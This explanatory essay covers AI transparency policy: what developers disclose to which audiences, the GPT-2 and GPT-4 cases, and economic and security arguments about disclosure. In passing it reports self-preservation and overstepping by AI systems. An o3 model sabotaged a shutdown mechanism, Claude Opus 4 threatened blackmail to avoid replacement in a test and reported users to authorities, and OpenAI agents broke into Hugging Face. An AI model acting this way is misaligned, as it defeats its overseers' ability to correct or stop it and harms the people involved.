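# Transparency and AI safety: when disclosing information about AI models makes them safer and when it does not

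## What can be disclosed about an AI model, and to whom?

A company that builds a large AI model knows much about it that outsiders don't, because the company chose the training data, paid for the computers, wrote the training code and ran the tests. Outsiders can usually put questions to the finished model, but its answers reveal little about how it was built and tested. In AI policy, transparency means giving people outside a developer information about its models and practices. The term covers very different acts, such as posting a model's size on a website and showing a regulator a confidential record of an accident.

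The debate mostly concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested, divides the problem into what developers should disclose and to whom.

### Kinds of information

A developer could disclose at least eight kinds of thing:

- The weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds. Large models have hundreds of billions of them. Anyone who holds the weights and has enough computers can run the model. Open weights are weights that a developer publishes for anyone to download.
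- The code for training, running and testing the model.
- The training data: what it contains and how the developer got it, whether by copying web pages, buying licences or paying people to write. As Bommasani and colleagues point out, this bears on safety (a dataset may contain images of child abuse) and on security (an attacker may have planted material in it), as well as on copyright.
- The computing power that went into training, which developers count in single arithmetic operations. It is a rough guide to what a model can do.
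- The results of safety evaluations, which are tests of whether a model has dangerous abilities or tends to behave dangerously.
- The safeguards, such as filters on the model's answers, monitoring of its users and protection of the weights against theft.
- Incidents after release. Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026), in *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, give the example of a September 2026 report by the developer Anthropic on misuse it had disrupted, including work on a system to monitor about 25 million SIM cards in Mali.
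- Internal deployment, the use of a model inside the company that built it. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, want developers to state, for example, how long their models work without human steering and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews.

Developers publish some of this information alongside a model in a system card, which describes the model's abilities, tests and safeguards.

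### Audiences

The widest audience is the public. Journalists and academics can read anything a developer publishes, but so can criminals and competitors. Users are a narrower group, ranging from people who chat with a model to companies that build products on it. Developers can also share information in confidence with governments and with third-party evaluators, which are outside organisations that examine a developer's models or practices. Rival developers share some information with each other too. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, announced an information-sharing agreement among its members in March 2025.

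These audiences need different things. Allison-Hope and Wallace observe that a benchmark score may be useful to a researcher or a customer and mean very little to a policymaker. Precision can vary too. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) includes a *Model Documentation Form* that specifies, line by line, who is to receive what. Five of its lines show the pattern:

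| Information | EU's AI Office | National authorities | Companies building on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of weights | To two significant figures | A range, such as 100 to 500 billion | The same range |
| Computing power for training | To two significant figures | Order of magnitude | Nothing |
| Main steps of training | Description | Description | Nothing |
| Types of data source | Yes | Yes | Yes |
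| Hardware needed to run the model | Nothing | Nothing | Description |

The companies receive the answers in their column by default, while the authorities must request theirs and give a reason. The form has no column for the public, and the code only encourages developers to consider publishing some of the answers.

Eight kinds of information and five audiences make forty pairs, and disclosures within each pair can also vary in precision. A developer can do well on some pairs and badly on others, so whether its policy is "transparent" depends on which pair is meant. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades developers' written safety policies, describes one policy that aims to share test designs and results with governments if a model poses a serious unmitigated risk, but does not commit the developer to publishing test reports when it releases a model.

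### Openness and transparency

Openness means letting outsiders use, copy and change the model itself. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) similarly calls a model open if its weights are publicly available, and a company transparent if it discloses significant information about its practices. Companies that publish weights vary in how transparent they are. IBM publishes weights and scored 95 out of 100 on Stanford's index of company transparency, the highest score in the index's history. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba also publish weights, but Stanford HAI found all three "quite opaque". Someone who downloads a model from an opaque company can probe it at length without learning what data it was trained on or which tests the developer ran.

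Open weights still allow deeper inspection than a chat window does, and developers of open models disclose more on average, though the three companies just named are exceptions.

In *Untangling AI Openness*, Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) object to calling AI systems "open" or "closed". An AI system has many components, such as data, code, weights and operating records, and each can be more or less open. They complain that American and European policy documents tend to cover only the weights. Which component is disclosed matters for safety because publishing weights gives attackers a working copy of the model that the developer cannot recall or repair, whereas publishing a summary of a safety test does not.

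### Two meanings of safety

"Safety" is just as ambiguous. It can mean preventing catastrophes, either from misuse, as when someone uses a model to help build a biological weapon, or from loss of control, where AI systems act against their developers' intentions and cannot be stopped or corrected. It can also mean preventing everyday harms such as discrimination, fraud and loss of privacy. Developers often use the word for both. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) introduces a system card that lists risks from bias and privacy to cybersecurity and weapons proliferation.

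The two senses can call for different disclosures. Everyday harms are spread across millions of uses, and Bommasani and colleagues note that citizens, journalists and academics are often the first to find harms of technology. They need public information, such as where the training data came from. Evidence of a catastrophic ability is more likely to come from a developer's own tests, before any harm has occurred, and publishing the details may be dangerous. Good reasons for keeping a weapons test secret therefore don't justify withholding information about discrimination. The categories overlap, however, because the same trick for defeating a model's safeguards may help both fraudsters and terrorists.

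### GPT-2: a model held back

The best-known early case of a developer withholding a language model for safety reasons is GPT-2. OpenAI announced the model in February 2019. It had 1.5 billion weights and was trained to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. OpenAI said in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it would not release the full model because people might use it "to generate deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale". Its examples included fake news articles, impersonation and automated spam. The company published a technical paper and a much smaller version of the model, but withheld the full weights, the training code and the dataset.

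OpenAI called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure it was right. It also conceded that other researchers could reproduce the model, but hoped that few organisations would do so at first, which would give the field time to discuss what such systems might do.

The reaction was mixed. EFF, a digital-rights group, took no position on whether OpenAI was right to withhold the model, but warned against hinting at dangers without evidence. Others suspected a publicity stunt, and KDnuggets' *OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019) discussed the accusation that the company wanted to generate hype. The suspicion was hard to dispel because calling a product too dangerous to release also advertises how powerful it is.

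OpenAI then released larger versions in stages, with 345 million weights in May and 774 million in August, and gave selected partners early access to bigger ones. According to *How to Share Dangerous AI*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, OpenAI knew by August of five other groups that had replicated the complete model. Some of those groups also chose a staged release.

Nine months after the first announcement, OpenAI published the full weights. It reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far", but admitted that it could not be aware of every threat. One group of partners had shown that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. It is still unclear whether the caution was justified. The danger may have been small from the start, the delay may have helped, or misuse may have occurred where OpenAI could not see it.

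### GPT-4: two reasons for one silence

In March 2023 OpenAI withheld much more about its new model, GPT-4. Its report included long tables of exam results, among them a simulated bar exam on which the model scored in about the top tenth of test takers. The report omitted the model's architecture and size, the hardware, the computing power, how the dataset was built and the training method. OpenAI attributed the omissions to "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models".

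In the GPT-4 technical report, OpenAI did not say whether competition or safety was the bigger reason for withholding details of the model. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, said the secrecy was mainly due to competition, and that safety would become an important reason as models grew more capable (Kahn, 2023, *With GPT-4, OpenAI’s chief scientist says the company has ‘a recipe ...’*). He told The Verge that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side" and that OpenAI had been wrong to share its research openly in earlier years (Vincent, *OpenAI co-founder on company’s past approach to openly sharing research*).

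Critics replied that the secrecy itself created safety risks. Ben Schmidt of the company Nomic AI told Vincent that without knowing the training data, people could not make informed decisions about where the model would fail. Vincent suggested that OpenAI might also be withholding a description of the data to avoid copyright lawsuits. Sutskever answered that "training data is technology" and did not reply when asked whether OpenAI could rule out pirated material in the data.

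Readers of the GPT-4 report alone could not have ranked the two reasons. The difficulty is a general one, because both motives recommend the same omissions: a description good enough for a rival to copy a model is good enough for a malicious group with the same resources. Some signs do help to tell them apart:

- A developer that fears only misuse has little reason to keep details from a trustworthy examiner who does not build models. OpenAI did say that it planned to show more to third parties who could advise it on the balance.
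- A safety reason ought to identify a harm and how the disclosure would lead to it. The GPT-2 announcement listed its feared misuses; the GPT-4 report did not explain what harm would follow from stating the model's size.
- Secrecy for safety should end when the danger turns out to be small or when others have published the same thing, as happened with GPT-2.

The last sign is weak, since commercial secrecy can also end when the market changes. In early 2025, after DeepSeek's open model succeeded, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company was "on the wrong side of history" about openness, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’* (2025). OpenAI released an open-weight model that August. Meanwhile, the nondisclosure that drew complaints in 2023 had become common among large developers, and several no longer disclose even a model's size.

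### One test result, five audiences

Suppose that a developer tests a new model before release and finds that it can guide a person with little training through a step in making a dangerous pathogen. The developer could disclose only that the model has this ability. It could also describe the test method, including who took part, what kinds of task they attempted and how the testers scored their attempts. Or it could share the full transcript of questions and answers.

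| Audience | With the bare result | With the test method | With the full transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Can press for safeguards or a delay | Independent scientists can judge whether the test supports the claim | Scientists can check the answers; attackers can follow them |
| Users and companies building on the model | Can add filters or choose another model | Can judge whether the finding applies to their product | Gain little, and hold a hazardous document |
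| Governments | Can alert biosecurity officials and demand details | Can run the test on other models | Can ask weapons experts whether the instructions would work |
| Third-party evaluators | Know what to examine first | Can repeat the test and look for flaws | Can check the scoring and the developer's summary |
| Rival developers | Know to look for the same ability in their own models | Can run a comparable test | Can train their models to refuse such requests, or learn how to draw out the ability |

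The bare result is enough to warn people. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* argues that such a finding must reach biosecurity experts and government officials immediately. Checking the result requires more detail. The same article cites an independent analyst who studied the multiple-choice tests OpenAI had used on its o1-preview model and could not tell from them whether the model met the company's own definition of "high risk". The analyst could raise that doubt only because OpenAI had disclosed what kind of test it used. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) also argues for publishing more detail. Some developers already share much of it with government AI safety institutes, but the science is young and testers sometimes work under severe time pressure, so more reviewers could find improvements.

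Developers have proposed sorting the material into three groups. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* recommends publishing the research question, general method, main findings and limitations of a study. Detailed methods and full descriptions of how an attack might unfold would go only to trusted networks, which include government agencies, selected researchers and other developers. Specific weaknesses that an attacker could exploit would stay with those who need to act on them, such as the developer and national security bodies. A transcript of the successful pathogen test would probably belong in that last group, at least until the developer had fixed the problem.

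What is disclosed, and to whom, also depends on what the test finds. According to the Forum, some experts want more disclosure than usual when a developer claims that its model lacks a dangerous ability, because outsiders need to check the claim and there is less to hide. If the model has the ability, researchers may publish little beyond an overall level of risk. The public would then see more evidence for reassuring results than for alarming ones.

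## How is disclosure supposed to make AI safer?

Publishing a test result makes a model safer only if someone reads the result and acts on it, for example by fixing a fault, choosing another product or passing a law. Supporters of transparency rely on four routes from disclosure to safety, and each can fail at several points.

### Outsiders find errors

A developer can get a safety test wrong by asking questions that are too easy or by scoring the answers badly. Outsiders can catch the mistake only if the developer publishes the method as well as the result and someone with the right skills has time to study it. The developer, or somebody with power over the developer, must then correct the mistake. The analyst who studied OpenAI's tests of o1-preview raised a well-founded doubt but could not settle it without more detail.

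Outsiders can also run their own tests on a released model. In May 2025 OpenAI launched a Safety Evaluations Hub, a web page about how it tests its models. Within days Palisade Research, a firm that studies dangerous AI abilities, reported that OpenAI's o3 model had sabotaged a mechanism for shutting it down, despite being explicitly told to allow the shutdown. *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know* (Goldman, 2025) presents the finding as a swift response to OpenAI's show of openness. Palisade could run the test because o3 was on the market, but it would have needed OpenAI's permission to test a model that the company used only internally.

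### Publicity changes incentives

A developer that expects outsiders to see its safety record has a reason to improve it. Michael Gerstenhaber, a product manager at Anthropic, told Goldman that the company shares its safety standards partly to pressure other developers, in what Anthropic calls a "race to the top".

For this to work, the information must reach people whose decisions matter to the developer, such as customers, investors and employees. They must care about safety enough to reward it. Making the model safer must also be a better way to win them over than making it look safer.

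Disclosure can create legal pressure on developers to adopt each other's safeguards. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues point out in *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) that American courts judge negligence by what is reasonable, which may be stricter than what is common. In a 1932 case, a court held that a tugboat owner had breached its duty of care by not providing a working radio receiver. Most tugboats had none, but a receiver cost little compared with the lost cargo. If one AI developer publishes a cheap and effective safeguard, a court could ask why its rivals did not use it.

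Kierans and colleagues also argue that careful developers can protect themselves by documenting their work. They cite research on nuclear power in which judges, lawyers and insurers confirmed that good records of how a company manages risk can reduce its exposure to lawsuits and make insurance easier to get. The argument is weaker for careless developers, because their records would help the people suing them.

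### Developers learn from each other

A company that finds a better way to monitor its models can save other companies months of trial and error, but only if it describes the method in enough detail for them to repeat it. They must still test it on their own models, since a technique that works on one model may fail on another.

Developers can also learn from each other's accidents. But early warnings might leave later users with less experience to learn from, if the first reports of harm lead people to avoid a product. *Breaking Bad News* (Meyer-ter-Vehn and Board, 2026) shows in a mathematical model that full transparency is still best for both early and late users if people learn only by seeing harm befall those around them. The result may not hold when people have other imperfect signals, and buyers of AI models also have benchmark scores, advertising and their own trials to go on.

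### Lawmakers get evidence before they must decide

An international group of 96 experts, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, described an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers. Rules made early, on little evidence, may prove ineffective or unnecessary, but if policymakers wait, AI systems may gain dangerous abilities too suddenly for anyone to prepare. Bommasani and colleagues responded by recommending that California adopt policies that generate evidence, including public disclosure, access for outside researchers and a system for reporting harmful incidents. California later required some disclosures in a law known as SB 53.

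The dilemma is sharpest for harms that have not yet happened on a large scale. In June 2025, Bommasani and colleagues counted scams, bias and privacy violations among the harms with clear evidence. They considered the evidence for AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control unclear but growing. Some experts looking at that evidence thought such dangers were decades away, while others thought harm to whole societies could come within months.

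More disclosure could narrow this disagreement, because companies hold much of the relevant evidence. Bommasani and colleagues observe that tests and simulations can inform a law even without evidence of actual accidents, just as people can predict that a nuclear weapon would do great harm without seeing one explode.

The California report's historical examples show what can go wrong when companies control the evidence. Oil and tobacco companies misrepresented critical data while policymakers were deciding what to do. In the tobacco case, suppressing independent research also weakened American states' efforts to protect consumers. The report does not accuse AI developers of the same motives, but the comparison does show that evidence is most useful to lawmakers when they get it before they decide and someone outside the industry can check it.

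### Cotra's case for publishing the evidence

In September 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who works at the third-party evaluator METR but was writing in a personal capacity, made a detailed case for disclosure in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic had just reported slowing part of their training after a wave of incidents of model misbehavior, and many people were discussing how outside evaluators could verify promises to slow down. Cotra thought this discussion was premature. In her view, developers' statements about loss of control are too vague to verify or disprove, and no company's public statements cover all the important questions.

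The underlying science is also immature. Developers publish scores on tests of whether their models behave as intended, but it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to do well on those tests. Cotra argues that the most pressing need is for much more and much better evidence. Evaluators should work like scientists, forming hypotheses about what could go wrong and finding ways to test them. They should then publish as much of the evidence behind their conclusions as possible, so that readers can reach their own. Readers would still have to trust evaluators not to lie, but would no longer have to trust their judgment on difficult scientific questions.

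She expects three benefits:

- Developers would learn what their rivals do in enough detail to copy it. Social and legal obstacles make it hard for competitors to share such details privately, so they learn about each other mostly from public documents. Researchers at AI companies tell Cotra that they read rivals' system cards and risk reports for practical guidance, but these rarely go into enough detail.
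- Scientists outside the companies could take part in setting safety standards. They would suffer from a catastrophe like everyone else but gain much less than company employees from moving fast, so they would probably strike a different balance between safety and speed.
- Outsiders could judge the evaluators. If an evaluator publishes only a verdict, nobody can tell whether the investigation was any good. If it publishes its evidence and methods, a developer cannot so easily hire a friendly evaluator and pass off the result as independent scrutiny.

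The last benefit depends least on anyone's goodwill, because any competent reader can spot a weak argument once the evidence is public. But readers can check only the evidence they are given. If a developer shows an evaluator a favourable selection of its records, the report may be misleading even if the evaluator publishes everything it was shown.

Cotra expects that lasting safety will require enforced technical standards that apply to the whole industry, in all countries. Publication would help outside scientists comment on those standards, but it would not give them the power to decide what the standards are.

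She also accepts that full transparency is impossible, because evaluators have limited time and developers insist on removing trade secrets. When METR investigated a break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, it published an appendix on its methods but withheld its prompts and code.

### When people act on what they learn

Political scientists and economists have studied disclosure rules in other fields for decades. In *Full Disclosure*, Fung, Graham and Weil (2007) use the term "targeted transparency" for government rules that require companies to publish standardised facts about their products or practices in order to reduce a specific risk. They argue that these rules work when people receive the information at a time and in a form that they can use, change what they do because of it, and companies notice and change their own conduct in response. The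 policy fails if any of these steps is missing. Users may ignore or misread the facts, and companies may not notice that users are reacting, or may find it cheaper to manipulate the numbers.

Restaurant hygiene grades seem well suited to this cycle. In 1998 Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display the letter grade from their latest inspection in the window, where customers see it just before deciding whether to eat there. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) compared Los Angeles with the rest of California from 1995 to 1999. Inspection scores rose, customers became more sensitive to hygiene, and hospital admissions for food-related illness fell by 20%. Customers switching to cleaner restaurants could not explain the whole improvement, so Jin and Leslie concluded that restaurants had become cleaner.

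For years this was a standard example of disclosure saving people from harm. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) re-examined it with more complete data and found that the largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had struck the south of the state before Los Angeles introduced the grades. Illness was therefore unusually high beforehand and would have fallen anyway. Other southern California counties that had not changed their grading showed the same apparent benefit. The grades may still have changed how restaurants and customers behaved, but the more complete data do not support the claim that they prevented illness.

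Since the late 1980s, the US Toxics Release Inventory has required American factories to report how much of each listed chemical they release. Hamilton (1995), in *Pollution as News*, found that companies in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in stock market value on the day the first figures came out, which is good evidence that investors were paying attention. Reported releases then fell by almost half in about a decade, though the numbers themselves are disputed.

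How far pollution actually fell is less certain, because the factories report their own figures. De Marchi and Hamilton (2006), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, compared these reports with measurements from government air monitors and found that large reported drops did not always match the measured ones. For lead and nitric acid, the pattern of digits in the reports also suggested inaccurate reporting. Other environmental laws became stricter in the same period, which makes it even harder to attribute the decline to the inventory.

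Until 2019, the US Food and Drug Administration let makers of some medical devices keep certain reports of malfunctions and injuries confidential. It then ended the exemption and released 6 million of these reports. A more recent study, *Negative Product Disclosure and Innovation* (Kao and Cunningham, 2026), found that the rate of innovation in the affected markets fell by 17%. Companies responded mainly to what they learned about their competitors' devices, and less to the loss of their own secrecy. The new devices were less ambitious but safer and of higher quality.

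This suggests that companies learn from each other's failures, but also that doing so delays new products. If AI developers reacted in the same way, publishing incident reports could make new models safer but delay their release. People who think AI is advancing too fast would welcome the delay, while those who expect great medical benefits from AI would see it as a loss. The effect was weaker for devices with no close substitutes. Leading AI models are fairly easy to substitute for one another, so their developers might react strongly.

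Breuer, Hombach and Müller (2019) found that when some companies must disclose information, companies outside the rule voluntarily disclose less. They attribute this to spillovers, as the mandatory disclosures already give market participants some of the information they want. AI laws often apply only to the largest developers, so smaller ones might disclose less. Total disclosure would then increase by less than the law's text suggests.

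### When nobody can act

A system card is less useful to most people than a letter grade in a restaurant window. It may be more than a hundred pages long, and readers usually cannot compare it with a rival's because the two developers ran different tests. Many people also cannot choose which AI model affects them. An employee cannot replace the chatbot their company has adopted, and the victim of a criminal who uses an AI model has no say in which model the criminal uses.

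Ananny and Crawford (2018) argue in *Seeing without knowing* that seeing inside a system does not amount to understanding it, and that transparency achieves little without the power to act on what it reveals. If a company's conduct comes to light and nothing happens, people may become more cynical and the company may feel less shame. On this view, asking for more documents can even distract from who can make a developer change course.

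The objection applies most to disclosures that only the public receives, and less when regulators, insurers or large customers, who can impose conditions, also read them. A specialist can also read a long system card on behalf of thousands of people who will not. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher whom Goldman quotes, says the people who need the information are "a minority in the world" who try to keep track of the technology so that it does not cause major unintended harm.

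### A candid report and its headlines

In May 2025 Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 4 with a 120-page system card. One test described in the card placed the model in a fictional company and gave it access to internal emails. The emails showed that a newer system was about to replace the model and that the engineer behind the decision was having an affair. The testers prompted the model to consider the long-term consequences of its situation, and they designed the scenario so that it could only accept the replacement or try to manipulate someone. The model frequently threatened to reveal the affair.

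The headlines said the model "resorted to blackmail" and "will scheme". According to Goldman, Anthropic also drew criticism on social media for disclosing that, in another test, the model had reported users to the authorities for conduct it considered unethical. Some critics said such results made them distrust both the model and the company. Few headlines mentioned that the engineer and the affair were fictional, or that Anthropic had launched the model with stricter safeguards than any of its earlier ones.

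Goldman worried that other developers would respond by disclosing less. A newspaper reader who compared the companies by their headlines would have thought worst of the one that had disclosed the most. That month's events can't show whether other developers reacted this way, because the article's examples of reticence came before the blackmail story. Google had published a late and thin report on Gemini 2.5 Pro, and OpenAI had published no system card for GPT-4.1. These examples do show that developers could already withhold information with few consequences.

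A few weeks later, Bommasani and colleagues cited the system card in their advice to California as part of their evidence that the risk of AI helping novices with weapons had grown. They noted that Anthropic had added safeguards because it could not rule out that the model needed them. So although the system card brought Anthropic bad publicity, it also served the purpose that advocates of transparency intend for such documents.

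### Does a duty to disclose discourage testing?

A developer that fears such headlines can keep its results secret or, if the law forbids that, avoid running the test. Economists have studied this problem for ordinary products, most clearly in Polinsky and Shavell's *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (2010). In their model, a company does not know how harmful its product is but can pay to find out. Buyers know only how harmful such products are on average, and cannot see whether a company has run a test.

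More companies test when disclosure is voluntary than when it is compulsory, because they can publish good results and withhold bad ones. Buyers grow somewhat suspicious of a company that publishes nothing, but they can't tell whether it got bad results or never tested. Testing is therefore less risky for companies than it would be if they had to publish whatever they found.

An example with invented numbers shows how large the difference can be. Suppose half of all products are harmless and half risky. A company earns 100 if buyers know its product is harmless, 36 if they know it is risky, and 64 if they think both equally likely. Suppose also that half of all companies test under voluntary disclosure. Buyers then trust a company that discloses nothing a little less than an average one, so it earns about 54.

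| Company's earnings | Disclosure compulsory | Disclosure voluntary |
|---|---|---|
| Without a test | 64 | 54 |
| After a good result | 100 | 100 |
| After a bad result | 36 | 54 |
| Average after a test | 68 | 77 |
| Gain from testing | 4 | 23 |

A company that would have to pay 10 for the test runs it only if it may keep a bad result to itself.

Voluntary disclosure produces more good news than mandatory disclosure does. This helps buyers find safe products but leaves them uninformed about the risky ones. Polinsky and Shavell proved that either rule can be better for society overall, but they found no simple description of when each one is.

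Two features of AI weaken the comparison. In the economic model, companies decide how carefully to make the product before they learn how harmful it is, so a test can change only the product's price. AI developers can respond to a bad result by retraining their AI model or adding filters, so they have a reason to test even if they must publish the results. The economic model also assumes that buyers bear the harm, but most victims of an AI-assisted pandemic would not be the developer's customers. If buyers care little about harm to strangers, developers have little market incentive to look for it under either rule.

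Liability can fill part of that gap. If a company must pay for all the harm its product does, however careful it was, buyers have less need to know the risk because they can expect compensation. Polinsky and Shavell found that compulsory and voluntary disclosure then have the same effect, and that companies still have a reason to test, because they want to know what they may have to pay. But if companies are liable only for carelessness, they take the care the law requires, pay nothing, and are as tempted not to test as before.

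It is also hard to hold companies fully liable for catastrophes, since no company could pay for one. American law limits what nuclear operators owe after an accident to the insurance available to the industry. Friehe and Schulte (2017) showed that a company may learn too little about its product's risks if it is not fully liable. But in their model, even a fully liable company may spend more on this information than it is worth to society.

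Penalties can have the same chilling effect as publicity. *Regulation and responsible innovation* (Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus, 2026) models a company that must divide its resources between building a product and investigating its harms. As a real example, the paper cites OpenAI, which promised 20% of its computing resources to a team working on long-term risks, did not deliver them, and later disbanded the team. In the model, the regulator can act only once the product is on sale. It can fine the company if someone has proved harm, and it may be able to ban a product whose harm is unknown.

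Figueroa and colleagues found that the rules leading to the best regulatory decisions leave the company with no reason to investigate. If the expected harm is modest, the regulator allows products of unknown harm, so proof of harm would only bring a fine. If the expected harm is large, the regulator bans such products. Proof could then save the product from the ban, but the fine would take all the profit. To get companies to investigate, lawmakers would have to accept some worse decisions by the regulator, for instance by limiting fines for very harmful products. The researchers focus on products that companies cannot easily modify, such as asbestos, so the result applies better to open weights, which a developer cannot recall, than to a model on the developer's own servers.

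Governments could make testing compulsory as well. Polinsky and Shavell accept this in principle, arguing that a government that could perfectly control which tests companies run should also make them publish the results. In practice, governments know too little to have that control. American rules require bicycle makers to test their brakes with a rider of 150 pounds, but not with a heavier one, and do not require them to test how long the brake cables last. Mattress makers must test whether a mattress resists a flame for 30 minutes, but not whether its smoke is poisonous.

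Such gaps would probably be wider for AI. OpenAI acknowledges on its evaluations page that older tests stop showing meaningful differences as models improve, so a list of tests written into law could be out of date within a year. A company can also pass every required test while avoiding the questions that worry it most. Kierans and colleagues cite research that found "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge behind formal compliance in Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster.

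A law could instead name the danger and let the developer choose the test. Someone would then have to judge whether the developer had tested thoroughly enough, and to do that they would need to see how it ran the test as well as the results.

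## Does publishing a model's details help attackers more than defenders?

Details that let outsiders check a safety test can also help someone who wants to misuse the model. Cryptographers since the nineteenth century, and later computer security researchers, have faced similar decisions about whether to reveal how a system works and whom to tell about its weaknesses. AI researchers have borrowed many of their answers. How well those answers fit AI depends mainly on whether defenders can use the information.

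### What each side gains

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) sets out a way to judge whether publishing a piece of research would cause more misuse than it prevents. It considers only deliberate misuse. It also leaves out the other benefits of publishing, such as economic growth and public oversight of science, so research that does badly on this test might still be worth publishing.

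Publication adds nothing for attackers who would have worked out the knowledge themselves or got it from other attackers. It also adds little for those who would never read the research, or who lack the money, equipment or skill to apply it. The attackers who gain most are skilled enough to use a finding but not to make it themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of ability the "Goldilocks zone".

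Who benefits depends on what researchers publish. A new scientific idea mainly helps capable groups that had not thought of it. Code matters more to less skilled people, since experts could write it themselves after reading the paper. Weights matter most to people who could not afford to train the model. Attackers can also learn from defensive work. For example, a forger who reads how a system detects fakes learns what to avoid.

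Defenders, too, gain only from knowledge that they lacked and can use. Three further questions matter for them:

- How many more people will work on a solution once they know about the problem?
- Does an effective solution exist?
- How hard is it to spread? The owner of a website can repair its code for every visitor at once, but a new kind of lock protects only the buildings whose owners install it.

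Shevlane and Dafoe reject the argument, often made by researchers, that publishing is defensible because someone else would soon publish the same thing. They reject it because everyone in a field could use it to excuse the same harmful choice. They think each researcher should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make.

### Weaknesses with and without a patch

Software flaws are unusually well suited to publication. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users. Attackers also have a fair chance of finding the flaw themselves, so keeping it secret gives less protection.

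Other weaknesses have no such remedy. In 2003 a computer security researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. The only simple and complete remedy he knew of was to stop using master keys, and locksmiths called him irresponsible. Some viruses, such as HIV, still have no vaccine. Research on enriching uranium favors attackers even more, because a centrifuge design helps a country build a bomb but doesn't help anyone defend against one.

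Security researchers have developed coordinated disclosure for flaws that someone can fix. The person who finds a flaw tells those who can fix it before publishing the details. The alternative, full disclosure, means telling everyone at the same time.

An example with invented numbers shows why it matters so much whether a fix exists. Suppose attackers who know about a flaw cause 100 units of harm a month until users install a fix. If a fix exists, it reaches everyone two months after the maker hears of the flaw. Attackers also have either a 10% or a 50% chance each month of finding the flaw on their own.

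| Expected harm over a year | Fix exists, 10% chance | Fix exists, 50% chance | No fix, 10% chance | No fix, 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish at once | 200 | 200 | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| Tell the maker, publish after three months | 29 | 125 | 956 | 1,113 |
| Tell nobody | 554 | 1,100 | 554 | 1,100 |

The figure of 29 comes from attackers having a 10% chance of knowing the flaw in the first month and a 19% chance in the second, after which the fix is in place. When a fix exists, telling the maker first is best in both columns and telling nobody is worst. When no fix exists, telling nobody is best, but only slightly better if attackers are likely to find the flaw anyway. Publishing an unfixable flaw also lets people stop relying on the system, a benefit the example leaves out.

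The legal scholar Peter Swire had already compared software with military secrets in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004). He sorted information by how much its disclosure helps each side:

| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Facts already in the public domain | Open-source software |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military secrets, such as the location of land mines | Warnings that trusted organisations share with each other |

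Whether disclosure helps attackers or defenders more depends on how much each side learns from it. An army that reveals where its mines are helps the enemy and learns little from outsiders, but programmers who publish their code can learn a great deal from outsiders, and hackers would find many of the flaws anyway. Swire argued that secrecy works best against a first attack and becomes less useful as attackers try again and share what they learn. This makes hiding how a public chatbot's safeguards work less effective, because attackers can query the chatbot thousands of times.

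### The case against secrecy

In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should not depend on hiding its design, so that the enemy could steal the system "without causing trouble". Only the key, a short secret that its owners can change, has to stay hidden. Security researchers now use the term "security by obscurity" to criticize systems that rely on nobody knowing how they work.

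Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, explain the criticism of relying on secrecy and apply it to AI. They concede that hiding a design slows attackers, who must first work out what they are attacking. But nobody knows how to build a perfect system, so some flaws will remain, whether or not anyone has published an attack that uses them. A company that trusts in secrecy may therefore think itself safer than it is, and other designers repeat mistakes that they could have read about.

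Openness also lets outsiders help find flaws. The US standards agency, NIST, chooses cryptographic methods through competitions in which every candidate's design is public and researchers try to break it. Many software companies pay rewards, known as bug bounties, to people who report flaws. This cooperation took decades to develop. Companies used to answer such reports with legal threats and attacks on the researcher's reputation, and some still do.

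Hall and colleagues think AI is at a similar early stage. The terms of service of many leading AI products forbid or discourage the work needed to find the products' flaws, and developers have told some researchers to remove parts of their findings. Hall and colleagues also recommend that AI developers adopt threat models, which state the attacks a system should withstand and those it does not protect against. They think AI researchers have paid more attention to what their methods guarantee than to what those methods don't cover.

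Publishing a design does not by itself make it secure. Hall and colleagues cite the security expert Bruce Schneier, who noted that open code helps only if people study it and its developers fix flaws promptly. Hall and colleagues do not demand that companies publish everything. They report that security researchers generally prefer disclosure in stages, with some form of publication at the end.

### Where the comparison with software fails

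Supporters of publishing language models used the same arguments after OpenAI held back GPT-2. Two master's students at Brown University rebuilt the model to show that withholding it was futile. One of them, Aaron Gokaslan, pointed out that people who find software flaws often wait only about a month before publishing, whereas OpenAI waited several. Richard Socher, chief scientist at the software company Salesforce, first criticised the delay by arguing that such models were not dangerous. When he published his own team's model, he said such models were dangerous, so researchers needed access to them.

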